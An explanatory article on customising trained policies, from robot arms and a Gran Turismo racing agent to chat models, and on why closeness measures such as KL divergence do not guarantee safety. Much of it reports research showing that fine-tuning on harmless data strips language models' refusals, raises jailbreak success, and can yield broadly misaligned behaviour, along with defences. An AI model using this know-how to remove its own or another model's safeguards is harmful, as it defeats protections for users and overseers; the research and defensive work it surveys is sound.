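# Customising a trained policy without retraining it, and what happens to its safety

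## What it means to customise a trained policy

Policy customisation means making a trained decision-making system meet a requirement that nobody anticipated during training, while keeping the behaviour its developers trained it for. The problem arises in robotics, game playing and language models. Training is expensive and testing is slow in all three, so developers look for ways to adjust the system they already have.

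Engineers might train a robot arm's controller on human demonstrations to pick up cans and drop them in a bin, then test and approve it. If the owner later mounts a shelf above the workspace, the same controller can drive the hand into it. Moroncelli and Roveda (2026), in *Certify, Then Select*, give the shelf as an example of a late constraint, and they simulated a similar one. Their can-moving controller completed its task in 56% of episodes with no added constraint. With a virtual ceiling and a wall in the workspace, it completed the task and respected both in only 8%. They tested five such constraints, including a moving obstacle and a limit on effort, and the unmodified controller violated them in up to 73.5% of episodes.

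### The definition

The arm's controller is a policy, a rule that gives probabilities to actions in each situation. The situation is called the state, and for the arm it includes the positions of its joints and of the can. An action is a motor command, or a short run of commands, which roboticists call a chunk. A language model is also a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next word as the action. A reward is a number that scores an action in a state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from beginning to end. Because each action helps to determine the next state, changing a policy also changes the situations it will later face.

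Li, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Q-Learning*, named the problem and defined it in two parts. The customised policy must inherit the properties of the original policy, and it must satisfy additional requirements that come from a new task. They express the new requirement as an add-on reward and write the full objective as a weighted sum,

ω · (original reward) + (add-on reward),

where the weight ω fixes how much of the old objective the designer will give up for the new one. For the arm under the shelf, the add-on reward could be a penalty for every moment the hand spends above a permitted height.

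Often nobody can write down the original reward. Demonstrators, for example, show a robot what to do without scoring it. Li and colleagues assume that the policy's action probabilities encode the missing reward, with the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the long-run value of taking that action and α is a temperature. The lower the temperature, the more the policy concentrates on the best actions. An action that the original policy was likely to take then counts as a good one, so their method, residual Q-learning, needs only those probabilities and the add-on reward.

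This solution affects safety because the customised policy inherits whatever the original policy was likely to do, and the probabilities don't record why. If no person entered the room during the demonstrations, they contain no preference for keeping clear of people, so the customised policy cannot inherit one.

### Where to intervene, and with what access

*PPGuide* (2026) follows a common division between methods that retrain something and methods that guide the policy while it runs. For questions of safety, it is more useful to divide methods by where they intervene, because each place requires different access and leaves different parts of the system unchanged.

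| Place | What the method does | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trains the network further (fine-tuning) | The parameters, training data or a simulator, and considerable computing power |
| Added correction | Adds a learned adjustment to the proposed action, or edits the action with a safety filter | The proposed actions, plus data to learn the correction or a model of the constraint |
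| Choice among samples | Draws several actions and executes the one that a judge scores highest | Repeated sampling, plus the judge |
| Sampling process | Changes the random input, or pushes the action while it is taking shape | The noise input or the intermediate steps, and often gradients through the network |
| Internal activations | Adds a vector to the numbers inside the network while it runs | Read and write access to hidden layers, plus data from which to find the vector |

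Access often determines the choice of method before anyone compares results. *Residual-MPPI* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) notes that fine-tuning typically needs additional data as well as the parameters and metrics of the original training, and a customer who buys a finished robot may have none of these. Residual-MPPI itself needs the original policy's action probabilities and a model that predicts how the robot will move. Methods that need only the policy's actions require the least access, because every policy exposes its actions. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) describes one that turns a sentence of human feedback into a fixed bias on a robot's actions. Such a bias can take the robot outside anything the original policy would have produced, whereas methods that work through samples, prompts or activations only select or reshape what the policy would produce anyway. But a constant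 shift in the commands carries no information about what the objects in the scene are.

Activations are at the other end of the scale of access. *RoboIRS* (2026) derives steering vectors by comparing the network's internal state during successful and failed runs. It tests them on π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction. Steering raised the policy's average success rate under distribution shift (in situations unlike its training) from 44.4% to 66.2% without changing the weights.

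Where a policy is customised does not by itself determine how it will behave. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) proves that, for one simple family of policies, those with bell-shaped (Gaussian) action probabilities, combining a frozen policy with a new goal at run time yields the same policy as a standard form of adaptation that penalises drifting from the original. The combination did better than the frozen policy in some test settings, tied with it in others and did worse in the rest.

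### How a diffusion policy produces an action

Several rows of the table make sense only if the reader knows how a common type of robot policy works. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a policy that starts with random noise in the shape of an action sequence, which is a grid of numbers with one row for each future time step. A neural network receives this noisy sequence and the robot's recent observations, and estimates how much of the sequence is noise. The sampler subtracts part of that estimate, adds a little fresh noise and passes the result back to the network. After a fixed number of rounds, a clean sequence of commands remains. The robot executes only the first part, then observes the scene again and repeats the procedure. On a real robot, ten rounds took a tenth of a second. Different starting noise can lead to different but equally sensible plans. When the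 task was to push a T-shaped block, the same state sometimes produced a path round the left side and sometimes one round the right.

An engineer can use this randomness to customise the policy by drawing many sequences and keeping the best, searching for starting noise that leads to a suitable sequence, or pushing the half-formed sequence in a chosen direction at every round. Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026) note in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering* that a strong push can move the sequence outside the range of behaviour the policy learned, so that the robot satisfies the constraint but fails the task. They work with newer policies that turn noise into an action sequence in a single pass. These run faster but have no intermediate rounds in which to push, so the starting noise is the natural thing to adjust.

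### Four meanings of "preserved"

Authors who customise a policy usually report that they have preserved something of the original. The word can stand for four different claims.

- *Frozen weights.* Nobody has changed the parameters of the original network. Anyone with both files can check this.
- *Unchanged support.* The support of a policy in a given state is the set of actions to which it gives non-zero probability. If customisation preserves it, an action that had probability zero still has probability zero.
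- *Closeness.* The new action probabilities differ little from the old ones, usually as measured by KL divergence.
- *Measured safety.* Somebody has run the customised policy, in the situations it now reaches, and found that it does no more harm than before.

KL divergence needs a formula. If p gives the original probabilities and q the new ones, then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) · ln( q(a) / p(a) ),

with the sum running over all actions a. The result, in units called nats, is zero when the two policies agree exactly and grows as q favours actions that were rare under p. If q gives any probability to an action that p ruled out, the divergence is infinite. A finite value therefore guarantees that support has not grown, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) gives this as a reason to prefer KL divergence to other measures of distance: a bad outcome that was impossible under the original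 policy remains impossible. For a policy that acts many times, one must also decide in which states to compare the probabilities. The definition in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) takes the average over the states that the new policy's trajectories reach.

A policy can keep its weights frozen, its support unchanged and its behaviour close to the original while its measured safety drops sharply. These properties compare it only with the original policy, and safety also depends on the surroundings. Safety can therefore drop even without customisation. Moroncelli and Roveda's can-moving controller had the same weights, the same support and a KL divergence of exactly zero after the ceiling and wall appeared, but it completed the task within the new limits in only 8% of episodes.

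Freezing a policy's weights guarantees little about the actions that reach the motors, because corrections and steering vectors are meant to change those actions. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) steered π0.5 towards a given target by adding learned offsets inside the network at every denoising round. Success rose from 26.0% to 52.1% on tasks with a changed goal, but fell from 86.5% to 73.2% on tasks where only the objects' appearance had changed. These figures count completed tasks and don't directly measure harm, but they show that a policy can lose competence even when its weights don't change.

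The same method does preserve support, meaning that an action sequence with probability zero keeps probability zero. This follows from a formula Gökmen and colleagues derive for how their offsets shift probability between sequences. The guarantee protects against a dangerous action only if the original policy gave that action a probability of exactly zero. A standard language model gives every word in its vocabulary some positive probability, and a Gaussian policy rules out no action, so the guarantee holds for these systems but gives almost no protection.

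An action can also lie well inside the support, look harmless when the robot takes it, and cause a failure later. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has learned to put a can in a bin and a mug on a shelf. Told to put the can on the shelf, it may grasp the can from above. The grip itself is fine, but the shelf leaves no vertical clearance for the hand, so the can will not go in. Moroncelli and Roveda encountered the same problem in systems that check every action before the robot executes it. An action can pass the check and still lead to a state from which the policy almost never proposes another acceptable action.

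One weakness of closeness is that it depends on the prompts used to measure it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) analyses this for language models trained under a KL penalty. For a small change u to the weights, the divergence on the training prompts is approximately ½ uᵀFu, where F is a matrix that measures how sensitive the model's answers to those prompts are to each direction of change. The parameters can move a long way in directions to which F gives little weight, with almost no increase in KL. Such a movement can still change the answers to other prompts, so small KL values during training do not limit how much the rate of unsafe answers changes in ordinary chat.

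KL divergence is also a poor guide to physical distance. A safety filter moves a forbidden action to the nearest permitted one, which often lies exactly on the boundary of the permitted region. Moroncelli and Roveda prove that this makes the KL divergence from the original policy infinite, however small the movement, because a smooth policy has zero probability of landing on the boundary. Even a safe correction of one millimetre can have infinite divergence. They also prove that if a share β of the original policy's proposals satisfies a new requirement, any policy that always satisfies it must have a KL divergence of at least ln(1/β) nats from the original. If one proposal in ten clears the shelf, for example, the minimum is 2.3 nats, and a policy with a lower divergence will sometimes hit the shelf.

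Most of these gaps arise because a policy's actions affect the states it reaches next. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) describes this effect in a fleet of simulated and real quadrotors, where editing the network's activations changes the current action and, through it, the observations the policy receives next. In Wang and colleagues' Residual-MPPI experiments, the planner could reach states missing from the data collected with the original policy, where the learned model of the robot's movement might be wrong. In one version of the method, they collected new data with the customised planner to correct the model. The tests used to approve a policy have the same limit, since they cover the states that the original policy reached.

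### An example with three actions

A numerical example makes the difference between support, closeness and safety easier to see. Suppose in some state the arm has three ways of moving a can. Action A is slow, B is faster, and C is the fastest but swings the arm through the place where an operator stands. The original policy chooses them with probabilities 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001. The owner wants more speed and sets an add-on reward of 0 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C, without considering the operator.

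A standard way to customise the policy is to multiply each probability by exp(reward/b) and then rescale, so that the three again sum to one. The number b is the price of moving away from the original policy. Among all possible policies, the result is the one that maximises

(expected add-on reward) − b · KL(new‖original).

To see why, call the reweighted policy p* and the sum of the three products, before rescaling, Z. For any candidate policy q, the objective equals b · ln Z − b · KL(q‖p*). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is largest, at zero, when q equals p*. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) connects this objective with the definition of policy customisation. If the original policy is optimal in the sense of Li and colleagues and its temperature equals b, maximising the objective amounts to maximising the sum of the original reward and the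 add-on reward. The KL term then replaces the original objective, so it protects safety only as far as the original objective did.

| | Original | Add-on reward | New, b = 1 | New, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (slow) | 90.0% | 0 | 75.7% | 44.2% |
| B (faster) | 9.9% | 1 | 22.6% | 35.9% |
| C (unsafe) | 0.1% | 3 | 1.7% | 19.8% |
| KL from original | 0 | | 0.10 nats | 1.20 nats |

With b = 1, the policy's KL divergence from the original is a tenth of a nat, and A is still by far the most common choice. Yet C has become 17 times as likely. Over a hundred independent decisions, the chance that the arm swings through the operator's place at least once rises from about 10% to 82%. Halving b squares the factor that multiplies C, from about 20 to about 400, and the arm then takes the unsafe action in one decision out of five. A policy that dropped C and kept A and B in their old proportion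 would lie only 0.001 nats from the original. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved, regardless of whether the unsafe action became more or less likely.

If C had started with a probability of exactly zero, it would have stayed at zero for any b and any finite reward, because zero times 400 is still zero. But this holds only for that one state. Suppose B is harmless in itself but leaves the arm in a position that never occurred in the demonstrations. With b = 1 the arm ends up there more than twice as often as before, and with b = 0.5 more than three times as often. The original policy's probabilities for actions in that position are therefore guesswork, and dangerous actions may have a probability above zero.

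## Fine-tuning a language model and losing its refusals

Developers train a chat model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. The refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model can do. A customer then fine-tunes the model to, for example, summarise medical notes or write in a company's house style. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies prompts with good answers and training raises the probability of those answers. The data may contain no harmful requests, and then nothing in the training rewards the model for still refusing them.

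Fine-tuning by itself guarantees little, because it changes the weights and nothing limits how far the probabilities move. The support stays the same, but for a language model that gives almost no protection. Customers can fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. When OpenAI offered fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, customers uploaded their data, and OpenAI trained a private copy and gave them access to it.

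### The experiments of 2023

The standard evidence that harmless data can weaken refusals comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They worked with GPT-3.5 Turbo and with Llama-2-7b-Chat, a chat model whose weights Meta had published. They showed that someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can do so quickly and cheaply by fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned the models as ordinary customers might, using Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about images. They trained for one pass through each collection and used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2.

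The safety test consists of 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5.

| Model | Harmless training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
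| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each collection came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt before and after training, so it cannot explain the increase. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2 went from 1 worst-grade answer out of 330 to about 53. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of refusals worse, but more passes through the data did not necessarily do so. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the most affected.

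### Re-tests on newer models

Most of the re-tests from 2025 and 2026 use models released in 2024. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 330 instructions. They trained all the weights for five passes over only 100 Alpaca examples, a total of 25 updates. The rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen.

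These losses are much larger than those of 2023, but the training was harsher, with a higher learning rate and far smaller batches. It also lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000. Guessing would give 25%. Few customers would use such a model, so the results for full training on 5,000 examples are a poor guide to what happens in practice.

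In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also trained models on a cleaned version of the ordinary Alpaca data and found almost no loss of refusals. An AI judge graded the models' answers to harmful requests from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit harmful help. After 300 updates, both models they tested scored close to where they had started. Average scores on three sets of harmful requests ranged from 1.13 to 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 1.00 to 1.12 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 2025 model.

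The disagreement probably comes partly from how much of the network the researchers trained. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds to them the product of two small trained matrices. In a separate run using LoRA and 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, Wang and colleagues measured 1.01 before and 1.00 after on the same Llama model. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA on 100 examples, the rate of harmful answers fell from 6.2% to 2.4%.

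But LoRA does not always prevent the loss of refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used it to train Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly. They repeated every run with five random seeds and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. The number rose substantially in every case. After four passes through Dolly, Llama models whose training differed only in the seed fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the requests. A developer who trains one model and tests it once will not see this variation, and may mistake a chance result for a successful defence.

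The choice of data matters too. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that, in models that take sound as input, training on specially selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's refusals) from single digits to as much as 87.12%. Random recordings might do less damage.

So fine-tuning on harmless data can still remove refusals, but how many depends on the model, data, settings and number of examples. The language models in these re-tests have at most 8 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest commercial models lose their refusals as easily.

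### Why refusals are easy to lose

One explanation starts from the fact that a language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token depending on those before it. A reply that opens with "I cannot" will usually continue as a refusal, even if the model has had no safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed this with the version of Llama-2-7B that Meta had not yet trained for safety. The model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the 330 harmful instructions. When its replies were made to begin with the first few words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

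Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the opening of a reply. Llama-2's chat version began 96.1% of its replies to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On harmful answers, the per-token KL divergence between the chat version and the base model was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

This makes refusals fragile. Suppose, for illustration, that a model begins its reply to a harmful request without a refusal 1% of the time, and that 90% of those replies turn out harmful. Its replies are then harmful 0.9% of the time. If fine-tuning on direct, helpful answers raises the share of non-refusing openings to 30%, the harmful share rises to 27%, even though the rest of the model's behaviour is unchanged. Qi and colleagues suggest that early tokens play this role when harmless data weaken refusals. Openings may also matter when the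 weights stay fixed, since *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift under activation steering.

Guo and colleagues tested the idea on two versions of Llama-3.1 to which they had given extra safety training, the first with 256 additional refusals and the second with about 10,000. Neither gave harmful answers at first. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the first gave them 85.7% of the time and the second 59.6%. The researchers then started each reply with a fixed refusal phrase. The second version's rate dropped to 2.1%, so nearly all of its loss of safety lay in the opening of the reply. The first version's rate dropped only to 34.9%, so the opening explains much of the damage there but not all of it.

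A second explanation concerns the weights. Suppose refusals depend mainly on a few directions in the space of possible weight changes, and would survive any update with no component along them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on a new task can't be relied on to avoid these directions. The first updates may avoid them, since two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. But the slope of the training loss changes as the weights move, and this curvature bends later updates towards the sensitive directions.

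The same paper derives a law in which the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time. A fourth power can arise in a simple case where a steady sideways push moves the model in a sensitive direction, by a distance that grows with the square of time. Near a minimum, the damage grows with the square of that distance, and therefore with the fourth power of time, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Such a law can only describe the early part of training, because the rate of harmful answers cannot exceed 100%.

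Guo and colleagues used the sensitivity matrix F from the discussion of closeness to look for the sensitive directions. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the sensitivity they measured for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. After 100 harmless examples, the peak sensitivity in part of the last layer had risen 11.2-fold for refusals and about 1.2-fold for science questions.

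They also replaced the fine-tuned model's last-layer activations at the first word of the reply with those from the model before fine-tuning. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing words over complying ones. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the last layer's output determines the next word almost directly. Copying it would restore most of the old behaviour wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

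Choosing data whose updates conflict least with the refusals helped only partly, which suggests that conflict between the new task and the refusals is not the whole problem. When the standard Llama model was fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples that one method ranked as least conflicting, the rate was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. With a second ranking method, the version trained on 10,000 refusals did worse after fine-tuning on the least conflicting examples than on random ones.

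Catastrophic forgetting is a long-known, more general effect in which a network trained on something new gets worse at what it could do before. Refusals may be one of many abilities that fade when further training doesn't include them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) mentions a related account called elasticity, in which further training lets a model revert towards its earlier behaviour because its initial training used far more text than its safety training.

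Fraser and colleagues tested whether the new content or the training process itself causes the loss of refusals. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with the Llama model's own. Training on these harmed safety far less than training on the original answers, and one pass through the Dolly version even made the model slightly safer. Changing the weights is evidently not enough to remove the refusals. Most of the loss of refusals comes from training on answers that differ from what the model would have written.

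However, general forgetting does not explain why refusals suffer more than knowledge. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, Guo and colleagues' Llama model lost 14 points on MMLU, while its rate of harmful answers rose by 69 points. A small number of sensitive directions and a dependence on the first few words would both explain this difference.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning can have side effects besides the loss of refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), as Fraser and colleagues summarise it, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure computer code, and the model then gave misaligned answers to a range of questions unrelated to code. Fine-tuning on one topic can therefore change behaviour on others, and a developer who tested such a model only on programming would miss those changes. The result does not show that ordinary customer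 data would have this effect, because insecure code, unlike Alpaca, is not harmless.

Further training on harmless data may repair only part of the damage from narrow fine-tuning in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a narrowly trained model described a skydiving scene that was not in the picture, and an AI judge gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. After additional training on harmless data, the model gave a judgmental, stereotyped description, which scored 55. The first answer was more wrong than malicious, so the judge's score seems to mix incompetence with harm.

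### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers that someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward scores them, and training makes the well-scored ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, which they trained to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions and use software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot policy, to pick up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original policy.

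Since any method can forget less by learning less, the study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while scores on older tests hardly moved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance only by losing some older abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

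They found that one number predicted the forgetting under both methods. It is the KL divergence between the original policy p and the new policy q, averaged over prompts from the new task:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) ).

KL(p‖q) reverses the order of KL(q‖p), so it is weighted by the original policy's probabilities. It is large when the new policy has almost stopped doing something that the original did often. In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while three measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. For the language models, a curve based on the divergence explained 71%.

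An invented example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay closer to the original model. Suppose a model answers a question with correct solution A 45% of the time, correct solution B 5% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards A and B equally can remove the wrong answers and keep the two solutions in proportion, at 90% and 10%. The divergence KL(q‖p) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If a supervised data set contains only solution B, the model learns to give B every time. It is also always correct, but its divergence is ln 20, or 3.0 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the correct samples gives the smallest KL(q‖p) of any policy that always succeeds, and that under certain conditions reinforcement learning converges to the closest successful policy it can represent. Their best predictor of forgetting was the opposite order, KL(p‖q), though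 both orders predicted forgetting well in the toy experiment (R² of 0.93 and 0.96).

They then tested whether the algorithm itself made the difference. In the toy experiment, they built a supervised data set from the correct labels closest to the original policy, and a network trained on it forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own answers does little damage.

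*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. It too attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to training on answers that the current model produces. Removing the explicit KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most tests. Supervised training on correct answers from the original model still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but collecting fresh answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially.

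There is less evidence about refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting on tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming, and closeness on prompts from the new task, which would not normally include harmful requests. Chen and colleagues included two safety test sets, but their measure of forgetting averages these with other tasks. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics and coding problems, improved accuracy and left measures of harmfulness essentially unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning raised them. Increasing the model's size from 7 to 32 billion parameters made only a marginal difference.

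The theory in that paper depends on a condition that follows from the reweighting formula for policy customisation. If the new policy is proportional to p(a) · exp(λ · reward), a small increase in λ changes the rate of harmful answers in proportion to the covariance between reward and harm. When correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to be harmful, the covariance is zero and the rate does not change at first. When harmful actions receive more reward, as the fast and dangerous arm movement did, the rate rises. A covariance of zero, like a small KL divergence during training, does not guarantee anything about the answers to other prompts.

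By contrast, *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) associates losses of safety with post-training that includes reinforcement learning. It compares Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, with R1-Onevision, a version that other developers trained further to reason step by step. Jailbreaks from one test set succeeded 19.13% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.07% against R1-Onevision. Because the comparison is between two finished models, it does not isolate how much of the damage reinforcement learning caused. It does show that developers cannot skip safety tests on the grounds that a model's later training used reinforcement learning.

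### Defences and what they cost

The most direct way to keep a model from forgetting its refusals is to mix examples of refusals into the customer's data, so that training continues to reward them. Qi and colleagues tried this in 2023 when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca data set. The harmfulness rate was 31.8% without safety examples, and 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% with 250, 500 and 1,000 of them. All three are well above the original model's 5.5%, and doubling the number of examples from 500 to 1,000 brought no further improvement. The researchers left to later work the question of how much the safety examples reduce performance on the new task. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies this reduction theoretically. In its analysis, the reduction depends on how similar the data sets are, how far their contexts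 overlap and what shape the safety loss has around the original weights.

Giving the model more refusals beforehand is less reliable, as Guo and colleagues found with 256 additional examples. The content of the examples may matter more than their number. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 256 examples in which a reply begins with harmful content and then turns into a refusal, which extends the safety training beyond the opening words. The model lost less safety when later fine-tuned on harmless data. Its win rate against a reference model on general instructions fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

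Restricting which weights fine-tuning can change addresses the overlap between the new task and the refusals. LoRA does this, though it is not designed specifically for safety. The table shows Guo and colleagues' results for the two standard models.

| | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
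| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 68.6% | 55.0% | 68.2% | 28.0% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 74.3% | 69.7% | 74.2% | 50.6% | 71.7% |

LoRA preserved both refusals and general knowledge when there was little data. With 5,000 examples, Qwen still refused most harmful requests, but Llama gave harmful answers almost half the time, though its MMLU score had dropped by only three points. A developer monitoring only general ability would have noticed very little. MMLU also does not measure how well the models learned from the new data, so the table does not show how much, if at all, LoRA reduces performance on the new task.

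Safe LoRA is a variant of LoRA meant to preserve the model's refusals. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), it projects the LoRA updates in selected layers onto a subspace associated with safety, which removes the part of each update outside that subspace. If *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* is right that the path of training curves, a restriction that suits early updates may suit later ones less well.

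The third defence penalises divergence where the refusals are most exposed. Qi and colleagues changed the training rule so that the pull of each token in a training answer depends on how far its probability has already moved. Let r be the token's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original. Their rule multiplies the usual update by

w = 2 / (1 + r^β),

where β sets the strength of the constraint. At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once a token has become twice as likely, a β of 2 cuts the update to 40% of its normal size, and once it is ten times as likely, to 2%. With a β of 0.1 the corresponding figures are 97% and 89%. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, which holds the opening nearly still while the remainder of the answer can adapt.

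The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat and three harmless tasks: summarising conversations (SAMSum), writing database queries (SQL Create Context) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The score is word overlap with a reference answer for the first two tasks and accuracy for the third.

| New task | Harmful answers: original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained | Task score: original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained |
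|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Mathematics | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

For summaries and queries, the constraint prevented most of the damage and lowered task scores by 1.6 points or less. In mathematics, it removed about a quarter of the improvement, 4.3 points out of 16.2, to prevent a loss of safety that was already small. The constraint made little difference to the safety of Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on these tasks, because ordinary fine-tuning never raised its rate above 2.9%. The method also requires the original model's probabilities for every training token, which are available to companies that run fine-tuning as a service and to anyone who works with published weights.

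A developer can also repair the damage after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues needed 10 safety examples to bring the rate of harmful answers back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. General test scores mostly held steady, but one Llama model lost 10.6 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Such a quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning had left the model's ability to recognise harmful requests largely intact.

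Ghosal and colleagues repaired R1-Onevision's safety without further training. A second model scored each step of its written reasoning for safety, and when a step scored below a threshold, the system inserted the words "Wait, think safely". The success rate of jailbreaks fell from 69.07% to 5.65%, and intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. Accuracy on a test of visual mathematics went from 65.2% to 65.0%. The method doesn't change the fine-tuned weights, so the protection lasts only while the scoring model is running, and it covers only the kinds of harm that model can recognise.

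## Keeping a racing agent on the track without retraining it

GT Sophy 1.0 is Sony's racing agent for Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic driving simulator, where it has outperformed the best human players. It often cuts across the grass beside the track, where it can keep the simulated car stable. Real grass gives less predictable grip, so a real car taking the same line could lose control. Wang and colleagues tested their planning method, Residual-MPPI, by trying to keep Sophy on the course while losing as little speed as possible. They had access only to its policy network, not the critic, a second network that estimates long-run reward during training.

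Sophy's training had already discouraged driving on the grass. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) lists the baseline agent's rewards, which include a penalty for the time a tyre spends off the course and a reward for progress along it. Training balanced the two, and the resulting policy still leaves the course regularly. Wang and colleagues wanted a different balance, but a trained policy network doesn't store its rewards as separate numbers that can be edited. Residual Q-learning avoids this problem.

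### How the unknown reward cancels

As the introduction described, the method assumes that the probabilities of the original policy π encode the long-run value Q of each action. In full, with α as the temperature,

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is the sum of exp(Q(s,a)/α) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. For continuous actions such as steering angles, an integral replaces the sum. Taking logarithms gives

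(1) Q(s,a) = α ln π(a|s) + α ln Z(s).

The probabilities therefore reveal the value of every action, except for a term that is the same for all actions in a given state.

A second equation links the value of an action to what happens afterwards:

(2) Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[α ln Z(s′)].

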